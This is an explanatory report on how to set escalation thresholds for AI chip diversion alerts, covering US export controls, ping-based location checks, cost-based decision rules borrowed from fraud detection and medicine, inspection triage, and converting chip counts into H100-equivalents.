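# Setting escalation thresholds for AI chip diversion alerts by the compute at stake

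## What a chip-tracking alert is and who acts on it

AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States bars sales of the most powerful ones to China and several other countries, but smugglers still get some there. A chip-tracking alert is a signal that an exported chip may not be where it should be, for instance because it failed a location check or stopped responding. Honest operators also set off alerts, because chips break, networks change and records go out of date, so someone has to decide which alerts to dismiss, check or act on. An escalation threshold is a rule for that decision. One natural way to set it is by the compute at stake, meaning the computing power a barred user would gain if the alert were correct.

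No government or company appears to have published a rule for escalating chip diversion alerts by the compute at stake. Parts of the system that would need such a rule already exist, and Congress may soon make some of them compulsory.

### Export controls and the route a chip takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces US export controls, has restricted advanced AI chips since 2022. The motive, according to *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), is that modern AI runs on these chips and states want a lead in access to them for geopolitical and technological advantage. BIS tightened the controls again in November 2026 with a rule on sales to third-party data centers abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

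Diversion means moving controlled chips, after a seemingly lawful sale, to a country or user barred from having them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one to two leading AI supercomputers. The true number could be far from that, because the more than ten schemes exposed by indictments and journalism establish only a minimum, and the rest of the estimate comes from statistical models.

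The way companies sell chips makes diversion easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels. Some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia. Others buy from a server builder (such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo) that has put the chips into machines, or from a reseller supplied by a distributor. There are only a few major distributors, but the resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. They must inquire when a deal shows red flags, and they may not avoid information to stay ignorant. Foreign resellers are liable too, but tracing chips through them requires company records abroad that US officials often can't access. By the time a chip reaches a data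 center, the official record of where it should be may be several sales out of date.

### How a ping check works

Ping-based location verification limits where a chip can be by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A trusted server at a known site, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered.
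3. The landmark stops the clock. No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the elapsed time sets a maximum distance.
4. Other landmarks repeat the exercise, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. The signal can have traveled at most 1,500 km out and back, so the chip is within 750 km, and no part of China is that close. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, and its owner could lengthen that minimum but not shorten it.

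This is why the method appeals to people worried about cheating. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares it with GPS, which is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters but which anyone can fake with about $200 of equipment. Ping checks are far less precise, with an accuracy of between 10 and 1,000 km depending on the algorithm and the spread of landmarks. A smuggler with a private optical cable can also fool a verifier who assumes ordinary internet speeds, because the cable carries replies faster than the congested public internet. The verifier can prevent this by assuming the fastest possible signal, but that widens the circle in which the chip could be.

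A fast reply all but rules out a distant location, but a slow one proves very little because congestion or a roundabout network route can also slow signals. After a slow reply, regulators have only failed to confirm the chip's location, which is much weaker evidence than a confirmed move.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports two further limits from a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to separate neighboring data centers. A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a machine in Malaysia rented over the internet to a barred Chinese customer would pass every check.

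Delay-based checks also leave a gap in time, because a chip must be plugged in and online to respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks therefore offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing, when distributors and resellers have the goods. A chip stolen on the way never checks in, and for some weeks it looks the same as a chip in a crate waiting for an honest customer to finish a building. US authorities have tried to cover part of this gap by secretly putting location trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to an August 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

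### Three kinds of alert, and how honest operators cause them

A chip triggers a wrong-place alert when the delay in its replies no longer fits its registered site. Either smuggling or a new internet provider would produce that mismatch. IAPS lists changes in a data center's connectivity and in global network routes as innocent causes, and treats a change in delay only as a reason to investigate further.

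Silent chips are ones that do not respond to location checks. The most mundane explanation is that the chip has failed and a technician has removed it, which happens often enough in a big fleet to matter. (A fleet is all the controlled chips that one operator is recorded as holding, at one or more sites.) The chip may also be too old. Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed self-reporting that its tracking tool relies on. An H100, from an earlier generation, could be where it belongs without the tool being able to confirm it that way.

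An inventory mismatch is a difference between the chips on site and the chips on record, and faulty records often cause it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS holds license applications and export filings, which add up everything ever shipped to a customer and do not show what the customer has now. An operator that scrapped fifty dead chips can therefore appear to be fifty short. Most operators have no legal duty to keep inventory logs, though one class of pre-approved data centers must keep them and report twice a year.

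A matching count is not conclusive either. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Judging by this case, inspectors need to switch the machines on as well as count them.

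### Cheap checks first, expensive ones after

In a CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made the most direct attempt so far to rank the methods. They assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in October 2026 that only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

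The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of each of the two remaining methods and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong evidence for choosing pings as a first check, but it is less useful for deciding what to do with the alerts, because Feldgoise describes a model of costs and detections and does not mention false alerts. A method that caught every smuggler but also flagged half of all honest operators could score very well on detections per dollar. Feldgoise still considers inspections useful, mainly as follow-up.

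Avellar and Grunewald arrive at much the same arrangement and specify the order of checks. Ping checks run continuously as the first line of detection. Video inspections, or walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera, periodically corroborate the results. In-person visits, the most intrusive and laborious option, are for high-risk exports and cases where something looks wrong. An anomaly in one check triggers a more laborious one.

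The two studies differ over the middle of that sequence. CSET's team would not accept video on its own because it isn't secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald concede that an operator could stage a feed or generate one with AI, but they rate short-notice requests for an operator to send back a particular chip as highly effective, which sounds a lot like the mail-in inspection that CSET rejected. The disagreement would matter a great deal if passing a video call closed the case, but it matters less if a weak check only helps decide whether to send an inspector.

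The reason to handle alerts in sequence is that enforcement resources are scarce. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for the agency for fiscal 2027 would close the gap. IAPS estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, so alerts will be cheap to produce, but they will be expensive to resolve. Feldgoise says that enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and that the broad aim is to disrupt large rings, which is a reason to treat alerts with more compute at stake differently from smaller ones.

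### Four steps of escalation

The possible responses to an alert fall fairly naturally into four escalation steps of increasing severity. This grouping is a simplification for setting thresholds, and BIS has not adopted it.

| Escalation step | What happens | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator query | The operator has to explain the alert and supply logs or other proof | Chipmaker, exporter, auditor or BIS |
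| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with the record and test that the machines work | BIS or an accredited auditor; a chipmaker, at its own customers' sites |
| Shipment hold | Further deliveries to the operator stop | Chipmaker or exporter, by declining to ship; BIS, through licensing |
| Public listing or prosecution | The operator goes on BIS's Entity List, which restricts what others may sell it, or faces penalties or charges | BIS for listings and civil penalties; the Justice Department for criminal cases |

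Queries and inspections mostly gather information. A shipment hold does harm whether or not the operator is guilty, and a public listing does more harm. An escalation against an operator who has diverted nothing is a wrong flag, and the harm it does increases steeply from the top of the table to the bottom.

Private companies can take the first three steps without waiting for the government, and sometimes they may have to. An exporter who gets an alert about a repeat customer has arguably seen a red flag, which under BIS guidance creates a duty to inquire before the next sale.

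### What exists now

BIS already reviews export records, carries out end-use checks overseas, places companies on trade restriction lists and imposes fines. The main working technical system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which has been free to customers since 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server telemetry and signal delay to assess location. It covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and the estimated number smuggled into China in two years is roughly four times that.

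On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced a wider compliance program. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, and will continue to visit customer sites after delivery. Voltgrid News found that the announcement gave no start date and didn't say what happens to operators who refuse. Operators will have the location data, and BIS will get it through audits. It is unclear whether BIS will receive anything between audits, so for now an operator suspected of diversion may well see an alert before BIS does.

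The rest, including the layered sequence that researchers recommend, has only been proposed. No general law requires location checks on exported chips or requires anyone to report a failed check, and BIS has no accreditation scheme for outside auditors.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the House a later text in June 2026 with a different reporting trigger. Under that text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS whenever a security mechanism, after reasonable time to verify or repair it, fails to confirm that a covered chip has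 not been illegally diverted.

Under the 2026 wording, a silent chip would need a report once the repair period ran out, even with no other sign of trouble, which the 2025 wording probably would not have required. The clause applies to "any covered integrated circuit product" and contains no minimum size, so one dead chip in a university cluster would create the same duty as ten thousand missing from a warehouse. Commerce could soften this, since the duty is optional and the rule would set the length of the repair period. The amendment also lets Commerce vary the required mechanisms by region and by party according to the risk of diversion, but it contains no schedule for what BIS should do with the reports.

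The bill also doesn't settle which checks would generate alerts. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 treats on-site audits and ping checks as alternatives and lets Commerce choose, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time to prepare. Huizenga's text rules out mandatory kill switches and any location mechanism that needs new hardware. Software pings would fit within those limits. Nvidia privately told one of the bill's backers that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America.

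In early December 2026 the Act was still a bill, moving through Congress with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate version had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senate managers had planned since July to include the chip measures (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Tech*). On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and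 cites Bloomberg's expectation that the package would be released within days. Both chambers would then still have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it. If the final version keeps the timetable in Huizenga's text, Commerce would have a year from enactment to issue its rule, so a duty to report failed checks might not begin until late 2027.

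## The decision rule: when escalating costs less than waiting

Whoever handles an alert can err by missing a real diversion or by escalating a false alarm. One way to choose between escalating and waiting is to assign a cost to each error, weight it by its probability, and take the option with the lower expected cost. This calculation requires five quantities.

- p is the probability that the alert reflects a real diversion, given everything known about the case.
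- H is the harm of missing a real diversion.
- r is the share of that harm that an escalation step would avert. A shipment hold, for instance, doesn't bring back chips that have already gone.
- F is the cost of a wrong flag.
- K is the cost of carrying out the step, such as inspectors' wages and travel. It is the same for guilty and honest operators.

There are four possible outcomes, with these costs:

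| | Real diversion | Honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | H | 0 |
| Escalate | (1 − r)·H + K | F + K |

Waiting costs p·H on average. Escalating costs p·(1 − r)·H + (1 − p)·F + K. Subtracting one from the other shows that escalating is cheaper when

p·r·H > (1 − p)·F + K

The left side is the harm the step averts on average. The right side is the average cost of wrong flags plus the cost of the step. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, above which the step costs less than doing nothing:

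p* = (F + K) / (F + r·H)

As an illustration, suppose that a step would avert 9 units of harm if the chips really are gone (r·H = 9), that a wrong flag does 1 unit of harm (F = 1), and that the step itself is free (K = 0). Then p* is 10%. At a probability of 20%, the step averts 1.8 units of harm on average and causes 0.8 through wrong flags, so it is worth taking even though four in five of the operators concerned are honest. At 5%, it averts 0.45 units and causes 0.95, so waiting is better.

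Each escalation step has its own r, F and K, so each has its own p*. An operator query will usually break even at a far lower probability than a public listing. But the formula only compares one step with doing nothing. When several steps beat doing nothing, the best is the one with the largest net gain, p·r·H − (1 − p)·F − K, which may not be the most severe.

### The same problem in card fraud

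The formula is a special case of the threshold that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives for any yes-or-no decision under uncertainty. That threshold is the extra cost of acting on an innocent case, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of failing to act on a guilty one. In the table above, these extra costs are F + K and r·H − K, which gives p*.

Elkan also warned that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. An exporter's lost sales during a mistaken shipment hold can count as a cost of escalating or as a benefit of waiting. An analyst who includes them as both will count them twice and set the threshold too high.

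One of Elkan's examples is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card transaction. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% of the amount if it approves an honest one. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance. Refusing a fraudster is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 one above about 4%. But the threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the transaction.

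*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler set of costs and gets a different result for large cases. In its model, the bank pays a fixed cost to investigate a transfer, whether or not it is fraudulent, and loses the full amount if it misses a fraud. The threshold probability of fraud for investigating is therefore the fixed cost divided by the amount. If an investigation costs €10, the threshold for a €1,000 transfer is 1%, so the bank would investigate one with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. For a €1 million transfer the threshold is 0.001%, and it approaches zero as the amount grows.

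The two models differ on what it costs to flag an honest customer. In Elkan's example, refusing a large honest transaction forgoes more income than refusing a small one, so the cost of a wrong flag grows with the amount. In Höppner and colleagues' model, an investigation costs the same whatever the transaction's size, though they note that a bank could use a variable cost to reflect the friction for the customer. Chip alerts look much more like Elkan's case, since holding up deliveries to a 50,000-chip operator costs more than holding them up for a 64-chip one.

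### What fleet size does to the threshold

Under the formula, more compute at stake implies a lower threshold only with a further assumption about how the costs grow.

Let n be the number of H100-equivalents at stake. Suppose harm is h per H100-equivalent and the wrong-flag cost is f per H100-equivalent, so that both grow in proportion to size, while K stays fixed. Substituting H = h·n and F = f·n into the formula and dividing through by n gives

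p* = f / (f + r·h) + K / (n·(f + r·h))

The first term doesn't contain n, and the second shrinks as n grows because a fixed cost is spread over more chips. The threshold therefore falls with size at first, then levels off at f / (f + r·h). Any fixed part of F, such as the cost of answering a legal letter, also matters less as n grows.

Again only as an illustration, let f = 1, r·h = 9 and K = 100. The threshold is then about 26% for a small fleet of 64 H100-equivalents, 10.5% for a medium fleet of 2,000, and 10.0% for a large fleet of 50,000. Nearly all of the fall comes between small and medium, so a schedule that set a much lower threshold for 50,000 than for 2,000 would need some other justification.

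When K is small relative to the other costs, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + r·H/F), so the threshold p* depends only on the ratio of averted harm to wrong-flag cost. As a fleet grows, p* falls if harm grows faster than wrong-flag cost and rises if wrong-flag cost grows faster. In the second case, escalation should require stronger evidence for a large fleet than for a medium one. The next table starts from a ratio of 9 and uses invented growth rates to show how p* changes as a fleet grows tenfold and then a hundredfold.

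| For each tenfold increase in size | Starting fleet | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averted harm grows 20-fold, wrong-flag cost 10-fold | 10% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Both grow 10-fold | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Averted harm grows 10-fold, wrong-flag cost 20-fold | 10% | 18% | 31% |

The case for lower thresholds on very large fleets depends on evidence about how harm grows with fleet size and about the costs of wrong flags. It also depends on r, which may change with size. If most of a big shipment has already arrived and few deliveries remain, a hold averts a small share of a large harm.

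At the other end of the scale there is a minimum size. Set p = 1, so that guilt is certain and no wrong flag is possible. F drops out, and the step is worth taking only if r·H is greater than K. The smallest harm worth pursuing is therefore

H = K / r

When the compute at stake is below a minimum, which is 12 H100-equivalents in the illustration, p* exceeds 100% and no amount of evidence would justify escalating. Höppner and colleagues' formula also implies a minimum, so a bank that pays €10 to investigate should never investigate a €5 transfer.

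Each step has its own minimum, so a case too small for an inspection may still justify an email. The minimum should also reflect all the harm the step would avert. A small case can expose a supplier who serves a large ring, and an official who expects that should include the harm averted by exposing the supplier in r·H. Similarly, Elkan's bank values refusing a fraudulent transaction at $20, partly because the refusal may lead to an arrest.

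### Dismiss, check or act

The rule so far has one threshold, but most alerts allow a middle option, which is to find out more. Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out the standard rule for this choice, which uses two thresholds. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without further tests. Between the two, the doctor should run the test and follow its result.

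A medical test is useful only if its result could change the decision whether to treat. If the disease is very unlikely, even a positive result leaves its probability too low to justify treatment, and if it is very likely, even a negative result leaves the probability high enough to treat. For chip alerts, inspecting corresponds to the test and holding shipments to the treatment.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both thresholds in terms of the test's accuracy. Let Se be the probability that an inspection catches a real diversion and Sp the probability that it clears an honest operator. Adding a cost C for the inspection, and leaving out the cost of carrying out the hold to keep things short, the formulas become

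lower threshold = ((1 − Sp)·F + C) / ((1 − Sp)·F + Se·r·H)

upper threshold = (Sp·F − C) / (Sp·F + (1 − Se)·r·H)

F and r·H refer to the hold, and C includes the trouble the inspection causes the operator. Suppose that r·H = 9 and F = 1, as before, and that the inspection catches 90% of diversions and clears 95% of honest operators.

| Cost of inspection (C) | Dismiss below | Inspect between | Hold shipments above |
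|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% and 51% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.8% and 46% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% and 24% | 24% |

Without the option to inspect, the official would dismiss alerts below 10% and hold shipments for those above it. If inspection is free, the official would instead inspect alerts from under 1% to about 50%. This range narrows from both ends as inspection gets more expensive, and it shrinks to nothing at 10% when the cost reaches about 0.77. A low-cost inspection therefore spares many honest operators a shipment hold and catches some guilty ones whose alerts would otherwise be dismissed.

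The table also shows an effect of fleet size that p* alone does not capture. If a fleet is five times as large, F and r·H are roughly five times as large too, but an inspection may cost about the same. Its cost relative to what is at stake then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which moves the case up a row. Larger fleets should therefore get more checking of both weak and strong alerts, even where the break-even probability does not change with fleet size.

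C includes more than wages and airfares. A query also warns a guilty operator, who can use the time to move chips or alter records. Advance notice of a visit can also reduce Se, because it leaves time to set out dummy servers like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. Waiting a day for the next ping is also a check, and its C is the harm that one more day of delay would do.

The model assumes that a test gives a yes-or-no result with fixed accuracy, which is a weakness when it is applied to inspections. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this assumption leads to too little testing when results come in degrees. BIS inspection results do come in degrees, as BIS rates them favorable, unfavorable or unverified, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*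 (2026). Unverified covers cases where an officer could not enter the site, find the customer or determine what had happened to the goods. These results should raise suspicion by different amounts, so the middle zone is probably somewhat wider than the formulas suggest.

### Turning an alert into a probability

The decision rule needs a value for p, which depends on how common diversion is and how strongly the alert points to it. Bayes' rule combines the two and is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 199 are the same as a probability of 1 in 200.

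odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The strength of an alert is measured by its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing such an alert from a diverted fleet divided by the probability of seeing it from an honest one. Suppose that 1 fleet in 200 is diverting chips, and that a certain type of alert occurs in 80% of those fleets and in 4% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the alert raises the odds of diversion from 1:199 to 20:199, which makes p about 9%. Under the numbers used above, that is too low for a shipment hold but easily high enough for an inspection, unless the inspection is expensive.

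Most people would guess much higher than 9% because they overlook how many honest fleets there are. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works through the same problem for software that looks for computer break-ins. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more. Axelsson expects staff to start ignoring alarms altogether when most of them are false.

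In the chip illustration, too, the alert rate among honest fleets matters more than the detection rate. Catching all diverted fleets instead of 80% would raise p from 9% to 11%, while cutting the alert rate among honest fleets from 4% to 1% would raise it from 9% to 29%. Nobody appears to have published an alert rate for honest fleets.

The likelihood ratio of a second alert multiplies the odds again only if the alert is independent of the first. Slow replies to two landmarks in the same hour may both come from one damaged cable, and multiplying their ratios would make an honest operator look guilty. A silent chip and an inventory shortfall at the same site are more likely to be independent, unless the same broken chips explain both.

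Base rates will also differ between places. Elkan proved that a probability calculated for one population can be converted for another using only the two base rates, provided that guilty operators trigger the alert at the same rate everywhere and honest operators do too. Where 1 fleet in 50 diverts chips, the alert that implied a 9% probability of diversion implies 29%. The base rate is hard to get because the available estimate of smuggling into China counts chips, and calculating p requires the share of fleets that divert them.

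Analysts can easily make two errors with this rule. The first is to compare a risk score with p*. Höppner and colleagues stress that the threshold works only for calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten cases rated 10% is real. A vendor's score of 70 out of 100 may rank cases well and still not mean 70%. The second error is to count the same consideration in both p and H. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome they are trying to prevent. If half of all diverted chips end up somewhere they do little damage, that is a reason to lower H. An analyst who also lowers p because the diversion may not be "serious" counts the same fact twice.

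### When there are more alerts than inspectors

The break-even rule assumes that the decision-maker can carry out every step that is worth its cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is far from able to do that. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, across every kind of controlled good. For China and Hong Kong, the Inspector General found 642 post-shipment checks on about 9.35 million exports between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or roughly one check for every 14,600 exports.

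When there aren't enough inspectors for every case worth inspecting, the rule is to rank cases by the net gain from inspecting them. Inspections start with the highest-ranked case and stop when no inspectors are available or the next case offers no net gain. If some inspections take much longer than others, the ranking should use net gain per inspector-day.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, proved that this order is optimal even if the agency doesn't know in advance how many cases it will get through. The agency is at least as likely to reach the first case in the queue as the second, so if the first has the larger expected gain, swapping them can never increase the expected total. The proof assumes that each case takes one slot in the queue and that the gains don't depend on one another. The second assumption would fail if, say, three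 alerts came from the same smuggling ring.

Ranking by net gain can give a very different order from ranking by suspicion. Using the same invented costs (f = 1, r·h = 9, K = 100), compare three alerts:

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Probability of diversion | Net gain from inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64 | 60% | 220 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 20% | 1,900 |
| Large | 50,000 | 12% | 9,900 |

The least suspicious case comes first, but it is also the most sensitive to the estimated probability, p. If p were 9% instead of 12%, its net gain would be −5,100. For large fleets close to the break-even point, a small error in p outweighs everything else in the queue, so it makes sense to send a query before sending anyone.

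With two inspections available, the medium fleet is the last case that fits, and its gain of 1,900 becomes the threshold for new alerts. Call that cut-off λ. A case now has to clear

p = (F + K + λ) / (F + r·H)

Scarcity thus works like an addition to K, and because it is the same for every case, it bears hardest on small ones. In the illustration, the threshold for a large fleet barely moves, from 10.0% to 10.4%. For a medium fleet it goes from 10.5% to 20%. A small fleet no longer qualifies at any probability, since the minimum size has risen from 12 H100-equivalents to 223. This is probably the best argument for thresholds that vary with size, because it holds even if harm and wrong-flag costs grow exactly in step. (It also tells smugglers which sizes are safe, if they learn the cut-off.)

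Evidence from workplace safety inspections suggests that how an agency ranks its targets matters a good deal. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. In one program, OSHA picked some of its targets at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that randomness to measure the effect of an inspection, which was 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. It also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the same economists put the gain at up to 16,000 injuries prevented and nearly $1 billion over a decade, with no increase in the inspection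 budget. They note that OSHA tends to favor workplaces with bad past records, which may not be where an inspection prevents the most injuries.

Targeting the workplaces with the most expected injuries did nearly as well as targeting those where inspections would avert the most injuries. This suggests that ranking chip alerts by p·H alone might capture most of the benefit, which would help because r is hard to estimate. But the comparison is limited. Factory owners don't usually rearrange their hazards to avoid being picked, as smugglers might, and BIS doesn't have a comparable set of randomly chosen inspections to learn from.

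Follow-up on inspections is a bottleneck, as is the supply of inspectors. Of the 642 checks in the Inspector General's audit, 99 were still open in the tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor within the 5 or 10 days that BIS guidance allows, and half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had failed to put parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. An inspection that nobody follows up averts almost nothing, even if the alert was strong. Its r is close to zero, so under the formula H = K/r, the minimum size for a worthwhile inspection is very large.

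### If nobody knows the inputs

Several of the conclusions need much less precision than a specific percentage implies. Any such percentage, including the illustrative ones above, can fairly be criticized as falsely precise, because nobody can state the harm of a missed diversion in dollars, and the cost of a wrong flag isn't much easier to estimate.

An official needs only a ratio to calculate the break-even probability, p*. Elkan notes that multiplying all the costs by the same number leaves every decision unchanged, and Djulbegovic and colleagues write the medical threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where, in their notation, B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. An official who can't put a figure on the harm from a diversion may still be able to say that missing it would be at least 20 times as bad as wrongly holding up the operator's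 deliveries. If the hold would avert all of the harm and cost little to carry out, p* is below 5%. An official who refuses to act below 50% is implicitly treating the harm averted and the harm from a wrong flag as equally bad.

Other results depend only on which quantities are larger or grow faster. Whether p* rises or falls among large fleets depends only on which of the two costs grows faster. An alert with a higher probability, more averted harm and lower costs than another goes first. The minimum size can be calculated without p or F.

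A rough range for r·H/F is often enough, too. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 30, then p* lies between about 3% and 25%. An alert at 40% is above that whole range and one at 1% is below it, so the exact ratio doesn't change either decision. For an alert at 10%, the decision depends on the ratio, and a cheap check may be the best response if the ratio is uncertain.

Without a formula, officials would have to rely on intuition, and evidence from medicine suggests that intuition can be far off. De Rooij and colleagues compare the probability of tuberculosis at which health workers said they would treat it with the threshold calculated from costs and benefits. In a Rwandan study, the workers' threshold was 52.5%, while the calculated one was under 3%. Calculating the threshold from the workers' own estimates of the inputs gave almost the same result as using figures from the literature, so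 the gap seems to arise when people combine the inputs in their heads.

The health workers weren't necessarily wrong. Many clinicians consider it worse to cause a death through needless treatment than to allow one by not treating, and when the Rwandan calculation included cost and regret, the threshold rose to 11.9%. Officials may feel the same way about accusing an honest company. If so, they can add a weight for that to F, where others can see it and debate its size.

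## Measuring the compute at stake in an alert

The harm from diversion and the harm from a wrong flag both depend on the size of a case, but an alert rarely includes that size. It may be a list of serial numbers for chips that aren't reporting, or a customs total that seems too large for the buildings that received the chips. Estimating the compute at stake takes four steps: counting the chips in doubt, identifying their models, converting them to a common unit, and deciding how far beyond the flagged chips to look.

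### Counting and converting the chips

Companies buy chips inside servers and racks, so their records often count servers or racks instead of chips. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes the internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. A July 2025 order lists 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips, for $804 million in total. Another order lists 2,362 H100 servers, for $578 million. At $3.2 million each, the modules are almost certainly racks of 72 chips, so the order would include nearly 18,000 chips. The servers, at $245,000 each, are probably the usual eight-chip type.

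Records can also list the same machines twice. Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers and signed a computing agreement for 2,248 modules with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Another Apex agreement covers 44,820 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), which is exactly the 16-bit speed of 249 GB300 racks. Megaspeed was probably renting out the machines it had ordered, so an analyst who added purchases to rentals would count them twice.

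The size of an order is a poor guide to how many chips a smuggler moved. According to The Wire China, a buyer who later reached a plea deal initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo through a company called Hao Global. The number believed to have reached China is 1,776.

The chips' serial numbers identify their models, and each model has a rate for converting the chip count into compute. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever supported number format gives the highest result. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed alone.

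| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 | up to 40,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 2.5 |

If forty B200 servers stop responding, the alert covers 320 chips, which equal 800 H100-equivalents or 12.8 million TPP. The two units agree for most chips, but the B300 counts as 3.8 H100s by TPP, because of its 4-bit speed, and only 2.5 by Epoch AI's method. An agency should therefore pick one unit and keep to it.

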